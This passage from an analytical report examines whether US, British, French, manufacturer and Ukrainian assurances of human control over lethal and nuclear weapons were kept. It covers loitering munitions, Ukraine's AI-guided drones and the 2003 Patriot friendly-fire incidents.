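Work's superior, Ash Carter, was more categorical. In September 2016 he said there would "never be true autonomy" in the use of force, because human beings would be involved. Wondrasek (2026) notes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, that Carter had issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, when he was deputy secretary. He had therefore approved a procedure for fielding autonomous weapons four years before he ruled them out. Carter didn't define "true autonomy",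 and he may have meant something more extreme than the directive's definition.

### From "in" to "on", 2020 to 2024

In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the command that defends North America against air and missile attack, argued for giving up the human in the loop in some systems. Senator Gary Peters had asked him at an Armed Services Committee hearing about human involvement in military decisions. O'Shaughnessy replied that the military had to "get away from" having a human in the loop and move to a "human on the loop", according to the official transcript, which DiNapoli quotes. Machines would do what they could do at "the speed of relevance", while people would keep the "key areas" where they had to decide for ethical reasons. He did not name those areas in the passage.

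Colonel Pelini's mistaken account of the directive appeared a year later, in a Pentagon news story of 3 February 2021. But the story also said that for small drones the "rules of engagement still require a human in the loop". Rules of engagement are a commander's orders about when troops may fire, and they can be stricter than department policy. Pelini may well have been right about the orders crews had that year, though commanders usually keep such orders secret and can change them at short notice.

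On 23 February 2024, the *Washington Times* reported Craig Martell's remark that a human could not always be in the loop. He was talking about far more than weapons. A large military automates a great many decisions about network traffic and spare parts, and hardly anyone had promised that a person would approve each one. His remark therefore does not contradict officials who promise only that people will decide whom to kill.

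That month Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, predicted that it would take five years for the US military to become comfortable with AI that recommended the best weapon or the best order in which to strike targets (Manson, 2024, *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, Is Just The Beginning*). He thought trust would come slowly because one terrible mistake could put people off for years. Part of what he predicted happened in about two years. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that an AI system helped to "generate and prioritize targets" in the 2026 war with Iran. Prioritizing targets is close to recommending the order in which to strike them, but it doesn't include choosing the weapon.

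### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American officials gave new assurances during the war. *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military AI by Georgetown University's CSET, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, as saying on 11 March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. In early April President Trump told *Time* magazine that he "wouldn't allow AI" to make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on 30 April that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions". He added that the military follows the law, but CNN noted that the law sets no explicit limit on where commanders may use AI in the steps that lead to a strike. The human decision he described therefore depended mostly on policy.

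That same April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual all the services use to choose, rank and strike targets and to assess the damage afterwards. It did not announce the new edition, which Bloomberg revealed on 25 June. The Pentagon has not published the text, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

According to Wondrasek's account of the Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes a shift from today's "human in the loop" systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reports that a Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg the revision had been years in the making and drew on lessons from past operations. A defense official said that the department's AI tools do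 not select and strike targets autonomously.

The new wording doesn't go as far as Wondrasek's conclusion that it "ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger". An "action" in the targeting process could mean launching a weapon, but it could also mean sending a drone to take a second look at a building or adding the building to a list of proposed targets. Amoussou describes AI starting certain steps of the process under a human's supervision, which fits the milder reading. Only the full text could show which steps the Pentagon meant.

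Even on the milder reading, the change matters. Summers argues that older military technology mostly improved the information people used to make decisions, whereas AI can reach the conclusion itself, faster than anyone can question it. If software finds the building, gathers the evidence and proposes the strike, a commander who approves it still makes the "final decision" that Admiral Cooper promised. The promise would hold no matter how much of the earlier work people handed over to software. Directive 3000.09 might not cover this change either, because it regulates weapon systems. Just Security notes that it is unclear where the directive would place what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

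The labels give a rather unsatisfying result for the American statements.

| Date | Source of the statement | What it covered | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 2011 | Pentagon roadmaps | People decide when uncrewed systems use force, for a long but unstated time | Kept, as far as public evidence goes |
| March 2016 | Robert Work | No lethal authority for machines, unless events move too fast for people | Unverifiable, because the exception has no clear limit |
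| September 2016 | Ash Carter | "Never" any "true autonomy" in the use of force | Unverifiable, because he did not define the term |
| February 2021 | Marc Pelini | No authority to leave humans out when shooting down small drones | Unverifiable, because the later orders are not public |
| March 2026 | Brad Cooper | Humans "always" make the final decision on what to shoot | Unverifiable, because strike records are secret |
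| Before April 2026 | Existing targeting practice, as the new doctrine describes it | A human starts each action | Narrowed on paper; practice unknown |

Nobody outside the military has caught it breaking one of these promises with an offensive weapon. After 17 years, with many journalists and campaigners looking, that is some evidence that it has kept them. The evidence is weaker for the 2026 statements, which are only months old.

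Competition could still change the policy. The retired general Ross Coffman told Schogol of the military news site Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were aiming to replace humans with AI, for example with weapons that fire automatically at movement. Work was worried about this kind of rival in 2016. However, claims like Coffman's about other countries' goals are hard to check and can be used to argue for matching those countries.

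### Britain's definition of "autonomous"

In 2003, Air Marshal Brian Burridge, who had commanded British forces in that year's invasion of Iraq, wrote in a military journal that "we cannot take the human, the commander, the analyst" out of the loop. (DiNapoli dates the remark to 2008 but cites an article from 2003.) Burridge's reason was that the law of armed conflict forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain, and he thought the last person before the weapon's release had to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

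Ministers later gave Parliament several versions of this assurance. In 2013 Lord Astor of Hever said that weapons would always operate under human control, and in 2014 he said, more precisely, that a human authorised every weapon release. The Ministry of Defence also said repeatedly that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

The last of these promises depended on an unusual definition of "autonomous". In British military doctrine from 2011, a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and work out for itself what to do about it. A weapon that followed preset rules was "automated". In a 2017 edition of its doctrine on drones, the ministry added that fully autonomous systems did not exist and might never exist, so its promise covered only systems that it thought nobody knew how to build.

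Whether a weapon counted as autonomous depended on the definition. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars and dives onto them. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Under the British definition it is automated, not autonomous, because it does not understand intent, so Britain could have bought Harpies and truthfully told Parliament that it had no autonomous weapons.

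A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments and asked the ministry to change it, but the government declined. Britain kept its pledge about autonomous weapons, though the definition made that pledge very hard to break. The British usage had some merit, since it distinguished "autonomous" weapons from the simpler automation that navies had used for decades. Ministers had also separately promised human control over all weapons, but they left "control" vague.

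The ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This description covers the Harpy, whatever it is called, so the policy now applies to weapons that exist. But the requirement is weaker than the one Lord Astor stated in 2014, because people can be involved in a weapon by testing it, setting its search area and deciding to launch it, without authorising the attack that follows.

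Britain's current rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, dated November 2024. The Cove gives their standard as "appropriate human oversight", which is similar to the Pentagon's phrase and equally open to interpretation. The publication covers all of the ministry's AI, including office software, so "oversight" may not be the whole of British policy on weapons. Still, the official wording has changed from humans authorising every weapon release to humans being involved and overseeing, which is a narrower assurance than the one given in 2014. No public evidence shows that British forces have used the greater freedom this wording allows.

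None of these phrases adequately describes the human role of judging whether a strike is wise. In British targeting, according to Summers, a policy adviser considers that question, while a legal adviser considers whether the strike would be lawful. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a friendly town against the troops. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, and a person who approves targets in a hurry is likely to skip that question first. A promise that somebody will authorise the weapon therefore does not guarantee that anybody will consider whether the strike is wise.

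### France's refusal

In April 2019 Florence Parly, the French armed forces minister, said in a speech on AI at Saclay, near Paris, that France refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond all human control. She also announced a defence ethics committee to examine such questions.

In both French and English, France's pledge rules out only machines that are both fully autonomous and beyond all human control. A drone that chose its own targets while an officer watched over a data link would arguably meet neither condition.

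In April 2021, the ethics committee divided lethal weapons with autonomous functions into two classes. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those for attacking, beyond the framework people have set, and can decide to kill without a commander's assessment. The committee recommended that France give up such weapons. It defined a partially autonomous weapon as one that may carry out some critical functions by itself but stays within limits set by people and under a commander's responsibility. The committee accepted these weapons subject to conditions on command, control and training.

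If France built a munition that searched a valley for an hour and attacked any tank it found, the Pentagon would class it as an autonomous weapon. Under the French scheme, it could count as partially autonomous, because a commander chose the valley and the hour and the munition could not rewrite its own rules. Parly's pledge would therefore not stop France from building it.

The French case resembles the British one, except that the French committee published its reasoning and said openly which weapons it would allow. The pledge is best labelled "kept" rather than "kept in wording only", because Parly had said "fully" from the start and the committee did not change the meaning afterwards. But people who heard only the joke about Terminator probably thought she had ruled out more than she had.

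### Nuclear launch

All three governments have been much firmer about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In its Nuclear Posture Review that year, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for the same actions. Britain also said that its nuclear weapons would stay under human political control whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

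The White House had made the American commitment a rule the month before, in a framework on AI in national security. The framework, which DiNapoli quotes, forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the rule is still in force. Wondrasek writes that President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026 reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, but does not list this rule among them. The Arms Control Association inferred from an order Hegseth gave in January 2026 that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints on AI. Trump's remark to *Time* suggests that he agrees with the principle, but it does not bind agencies.

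Congress has meanwhile been moving towards a law. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions. The defense act for fiscal year 2025 included a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act, still a bill, would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association.

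This promise has come so much closer to law than the others probably for several reasons. It covers a single decision, which one person makes in the United States, so people hardly argue about where the loop starts and ends. The military also gives up little by keeping it. A crew that waits too long to approve its Phalanx gun may lose the ship, whereas a president who waits still has submarines at sea that can retaliate later. And a mistake would be so terrible that even enthusiasts hesitate. Shanahan, when he ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

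The pressures Singer described exist here in a weaker form. Soviet leaders feared that a first strike would kill them and cut their communications, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on the order to retaliate without them. Perimeter reportedly still left the last step to officers in a bunker. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, proposed that the United States consider an automated response, arguing that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time. The government did not take up the idea.

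The promise has also narrowed on its way into law. The 2022 and 2024 texts covered actions critical to "informing" a decision to start or end nuclear use, which ought to include judging whether a radar warning is real. The Senate clause covers only the decision to launch or detonate. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June 2026 that would also have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out of its draft.

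On public evidence, all three countries have kept the central promise that a person decides on launch. None of them has launched a nuclear weapon in war since making it, so the evidence is their stated policy and what is known of their procedures. Outsiders cannot verify the part about informing the decision, because governments keep their warning and command systems secret. That part may also be the hardest to keep. The Senate's clause would be satisfied even if AI assessed the warning and drew up the options, and the president had a few minutes to choose between them.

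## Loitering munitions

Loitering munitions are explosive drones that wait over an area, then dive onto a target and explode. One example is the Israeli Harpy, which Britain could have bought without breaking its pledge on autonomous weapons. Most manufacturers promise that a person approves each strike. Armies have used these weapons in several recent wars, so there is some evidence against which to check that promise, but much of it comes from people with a commercial interest or a motive to accuse an enemy.

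### From launch to impact

An operator chooses an area and launches the munition towards it. The remaining steps are to search the area, detect a possible target, select it, approve the attack and steer the munition down. Designs differ in which of these steps a person performs and which the software performs.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. As Bode and Watts explain in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), the operator sets the area and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy, which can fly for nine hours, goes there by itself and circles until it picks up a matching signal. It then homes in on the radar and explodes, without anyone having to approve the attack. If the crew switches the radar off in time, the Harpy goes back to circling.

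IAI sold versions of the Harpy, a weapon that could leave humans out of the loop, to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Israel had been exporting it for years by 2009, when Singer collected assurances such as Eliot Cohen's, so some assurances were already out of date when people gave them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) criticizes the debate for often treating autonomy in lethal weapons as something still to come.

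Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any army has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode. The Harpy is easier to justify than most autonomous weapons because it targets air-defence radars, which hardly anyone except a military operates.

IAI put a person back in the loop with its next design, the Harop, which it began working on in the late 1990s and unveiled in 2009. The Harop has a camera and a two-way radio link. It flies itself to a holding area and waits. The operator then directs it towards a target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target and dives, but the operator can call off the attack and try again with the same munition. IAI advertises the Harop as having a human in the loop.

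The Harop probably had an operator because software of the time was bad at recognising its targets. IAI meant it for valuable mobile targets, which may not emit a radar signal, so somebody had to recognise them by looking at the picture. If that was the main reason for having an operator, it weakens as the software improves.

The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade, a smaller weapon that one soldier can carry. The operator chooses what the camera views, and the onboard computer flies the weapon. Once the operator designates a target, the Switchblade follows it even if it moves. Early versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a target after losing their radio link, according to Just Security, but operators usually kept control until the final dive.

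| Step | Harpy | Harop | Switchblade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the area | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Search it | Munition | Operator, watching the video | Operator, pointing the camera |
| Detect a possible target | Munition, from a radar signal | Operator | Operator, perhaps with help from recognition software |
| Select the target | Munition | Operator | Operator |
| Approve the attack | Nobody | Operator | Operator |
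| Steer the final dive | Munition | Munition | Munition |

### What 24 munitions had in common

Bode and Watts used brochures, government releases and press reports up to April 2023 to catalogue 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertised most of them as having a human in the loop, and most had a way to abort a strike, for example if a civilian walked into view. All 24 could do at least some of their own navigation. At least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or objects.

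Bode and Watts's main finding is that many of these weapons appear to have a "latent" ability to find and attack targets without the operator approval they officially require. They worry that this approval may become "more nominal than meaningful", because soldiers under fire are prone to automation bias. They also think an army that has this ability may eventually use it.

Loitering munitions were also increasingly built to attack people. The Harpy was designed to attack radars, but 14 of the 24 munitions could carry warheads designed to kill people, and makers advertised 18 for use in towns and cities. The munitions for attacking people or armour had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres and could stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours. A munition with a range of 50 kilometres could reach any point in an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If software chose the target, the person who launched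 the munition might know very little about where in that area it would explode.

Bode and Watts say they cannot tell whether anyone uses the latent abilities. They picked the sample by hand, as in their air-defence study, so it does not show that a third of all loitering munitions recognise targets. Marketing is also a poor guide to how autonomous a weapon is. They quote Michael Horowitz, who says the "autonomy" companies boast about often means steering towards a target that a human has identified. At the time of the study, as far as Bode and Watts could tell, munitions in service still needed a person's authorisation to attack.

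In 2019 the Australian company DefendTex went further than the other manufacturers and said its systems "will never be autonomous", meaning that they would never find and attack a target without a person's authorisation. Its Drone 40 is one of the eight munitions in the catalogue that appear to have recognition software. Such software can propose a target and wait for a person to authorise the attack, so the promise can still hold, but only as long as the software continues to wait for authorisation.

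Anduril's Altius shows the same dependence more clearly. The Altius 600 and 700 can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups under a single operator, and according to Just Security they could count as autonomous weapons by some measures. Anduril's chief executive described in 2023 how the operator approves each engagement. That approval depends on how Anduril has set up the system and on the procedures its users follow. An army could presumably remove it by changing an order and some software, and an outsider looking at the drone would see no difference.

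Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that armed forces built their rules around hardware that stays the same for years, whereas a software update can greatly extend a drone's abilities within a week. It is unclear whether switching on an ability the weapon already had would be a change substantial enough to trigger a new review under the Pentagon's 2023 directive.

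Replicator was an American programme that aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected faster data processing to push people into supervisory roles. The officials' promise was vague enough that both could turn out to be right, because a supervisor who can stop a swarm of drones is arguably in control of it.

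### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition attacked on its own comes from one paragraph of a UN report more than 500 pages long. The report, introduced by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021*, covered fighting in March 2020 between Libya's Government of National Accord and General Khalifa Haftar's forces. The government's side had the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM.

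In the passage reprinted in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by either larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

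Many news outlets reported this as the first time a drone had attacked soldiers on its own, but the panel had established much less. Because the panel used the word "or", readers cannot tell whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone hit any particular convoy. An operator may still use a data link with a munition that doesn't need one. Even the lack of a link doesn't prove that software chose the target, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without one. The panel did call the weapon's ability "fire, forget and find", which suggests that it believed the munitions could search for targets, but it never said outright that they were in an autonomous mode. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that the munitions had killed anyone.

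STM denied the story, as Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Bode and Watts quote Hakan Güleryüz, STM's chief executive at the time, as saying that the company believed "ethically a human should be involved in the loop". STM said that operators controlled every mission and that the Kargu-2 used autonomy only for navigation.

A 2018 promotional video called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone", and before the UN report STM advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Afterwards it dropped the word "autonomous" from the drone's description and said that an operator performed the strike. Bode and Watts think that the wording changed but the technology probably did not. This seems right, but the denial could still be true. If STM had exaggerated the drone's autonomy to attract buyers, it would also have had to backtrack once the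 UN took the advertising seriously.

### How jamming moved the last steps onto the drone

In Ukraine, the pressure to automate came mostly from radio jamming. Both sides depend on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Many of them do not loiter for long, but like loitering munitions, they crash into their targets. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out the signal, so the pilot loses contact with the drone as it gets close.

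Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a munition through the last part of its flight. The pilot finds a target and locks the software onto it while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, and the software follows the target in the camera image until impact. The pilot still selects the target and approves the attack, but if the link fails, nobody can call the attack off. Jamming therefore tends to remove the pilot's ability to abort an attack before it removes the ability to approve one. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes another 18 seconds to reach its target, which is long enough for a civilian to come round a corner.

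Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*, reported for Reuters that Ukraine was using dozens of AI systems because jamming had made piloted drones less effective. According to a summary of that report by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, piloted FPV drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time under jamming, with rates as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. Jammers had spread from the most valuable targets to ordinary vehicles and trenches.

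Hit rates for guided drones are harder to find. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* says early tests found them far more likely to hit. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, gives more precise results from an official trial. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed, which required two hits.

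Here is what these rates would mean for 100 drones, and for a unit that wants 30 hits.

| Drones | Hit rate | Hits from 100 drones | Drones needed for 30 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pilots, jammed | As low as 10% | 10 | 300 |
| Most pilots, jammed | 30–50% | 30–50 | 60–100 |
| Terminal guidance, at the trial's pass mark | 67% | 67 | 45 |

The last row needs some caution because it gives a pass mark rather than a hit rate. A drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of getting at least two hits in three attempts. If all seven companies' drones had hit only half the time, there would have been about a 6 per cent chance of six or more companies passing, so the typical hit rate in the trial was probably above half. Rates in combat could well be lower, because the ministry does not mention any jamming during the trial and nobody was trying to shoot the drones down.

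Even so, armies have an obvious incentive to use AI guidance. It helps new pilots most, and an army that keeps losing experienced pilots will have many new ones. The ministry reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting number.

The software may also weaken the pilot's judgment before the lock. Martyshchenko's report on Ukrainian units, *Знайшов – уразив*, quotes an enthusiast as saying that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a little square around it when the pilot may not even see it. A pilot who approves a square without being able to tell what is inside it is in the loop, but is mostly relying on the software's identification of the target.

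A jammer that reaches far enough can cut the link before the pilot has found anything to lock onto. The drone must then choose a target by itself or fail. As an alternative to autonomy, both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. The cable keeps a person in the loop but limits how far the drone can fly. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (LB.ua, October 2026) discusses why jamming may stop working against AI guidance and whether decoys could fool it instead.

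### From Spiderweb to "Terminator mode"

The available evidence suggests that people still chose the targets for most of the war in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged in 2025 that drones with machine vision still needed people to distinguish targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that Ukraine's systems typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own.

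In June 2025 Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators selected the final targets on their screens. The drones could identify and rank targets with onboard software, and correct their course if they lost the signal. The raid is a confirmed use of AI-assisted drones with a human in the loop, but it is unclear how many drones lost contact and had to finish the attack without an operator.

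Russia's V2U may go further. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition and said Russia had deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, including where radio control is impossible. A wartime intelligence service has a motive to make enemy weapons sound sinister, but it also has better access to the wreckage than anyone else outside Russia. The claim concerns the V2U's capabilities and does not establish that it chose the target in any particular attack.

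The boldest claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In June 2026 he said that a Ukrainian unit had tested fully autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar, in the Donetsk region, about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal puts the number of drones at ten. They flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front and switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", searching for targets and attacking whatever they found. Glavnoe, a Ukrainian news site, quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video. Footage from piloted drones that later inspected the area showed that the targets hit included "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

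If this happened as described, humans were out of the loop and the drones killed people. But Kokhanovskyy was not there, and nobody saw the strikes as they happened. The piloted drones could only show dead soldiers at a heavily contested part of the front, where many other things might have killed them. Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, although admitting to a legally awkward experiment would not obviously help sales. He said the unit never adopted the method more widely.

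Ukraine's stated policy bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, but officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rules, Tom's Hardware reports. Small Wars Journal describes a broader ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry buying terminal guidance. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian commander as saying that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions, though his statement covers only one unit.

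### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The strongest evidence so far comes from a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A small Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported the investigators' findings in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The investigators said that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and that, once it was close, software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

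Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), lists the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniya drones of this type had cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have seen the picture or stopped the attack. They contained Jetson Orin minicomputers, which the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and code showing what kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

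A drone with no antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates, so the camera and the code are the most important evidence. The *Times* photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and has not been independently checked. Still, this is far better evidence than the UN panel offered for Libya. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones may leave no video or operator's log for investigators, but a readable computer in an unexploded drone can partly make up for that.

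Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The software may not have decided to kill them, since people chose the gas station and the drone seems to have crashed on its way to the tanks. Arguably, the gas station was the target and the software only chose where to hit it. But nobody could approve that choice or call off the attack, so humans were out of the loop for the last decision.

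Ukraine is running similar experiments. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the *Times* that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported any deaths from these tests. Fedorov's statement carries more weight than Kokhanovskyy's because Fedorov had run the ministry and was describing something hard to reconcile with its public position.

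### How the assurances came out

| Date | Assurance | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2009 | IAI: the Harop has a human in the loop | Kept, as far as public evidence goes |
| 2019 | DefendTex: its munitions will "never" attack without a person's authorisation | Unverifiable, because the software's settings are not public |
| 2021 | STM: operators control every Kargu-2 strike | Unverifiable, because neither STM nor the UN panel published records of the strikes in Libya |
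| 2023 | Anduril: the operator decides on each Altius engagement | Unverifiable, because the evidence is the company's own account |
| 2023 | US officials, on Replicator: humans will "always" be in control | Unverifiable, because "control" could mean supervision |
| Undated | Ukraine's defence ministry: a human decides on each strike | Narrowed, on the former minister's account |

The Russian attack is the best-documented case of a drone with nobody in the loop, but Russia did not break any promise in the table, because it had made none of them.

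Ukraine's assurance is the hardest to label. The ministry wrote that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". This is probably true of the guided drones it was describing, because a pilot locks them onto a target. It would be true of the Crimean tests only if launching a drone to look for a target counts as deciding to strike. If the ministry defended the tests on that basis, the label would have to change to "kept in wording only".

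## Human approval in Patriot batteries and AI-generated target lists

A person can approve every attack, as promised, and still have almost no chance of catching a mistake. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the US Army's Patriot batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq while trained crews sat at the controls. More recent disputes, over Israeli strikes in Gaza and American strikes in Iran, concern people who approve targets that software helped to find.

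### How Patriot crews came to trust the automatic mode

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Like the Phalanx gun, it has a semi-automatic mode with a human in the loop and an automatic mode with a human on the loop, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Brookings reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, described the Patriot as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override", a phrase that blurs the two modes.

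John Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use its automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and early studies by Hawley and colleagues suggested that its software could not reliably handle ambiguous cases.

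The Army dropped this caution in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to work through each step. The automatic mode seemed to succeed, and the Army kept using it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper about the dangers of trusting such automation, but he "got nowhere" with the people developing the system and its training. The Army then shortened the training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. In a July 2003 briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and that some of their skills for following other air traffic had "atrophied".

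### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

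Much had already gone wrong by then. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them.

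The ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. The two times may have been measured from different moments. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. American investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

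Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted each target checked again before firing, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone set a launcher to ready, which in effect put a human back in the loop.

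On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

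US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and that the centre ordered the launch. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together could produce false tracks when they followed the same aircraft, so the matching reports may have shared a cause and been weak evidence of a missile.

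If Hawley is right, the person who gave the order did not know it would fire the missile, though a record of the orders would still show a human in the loop.

### Rare errors, rarer missiles

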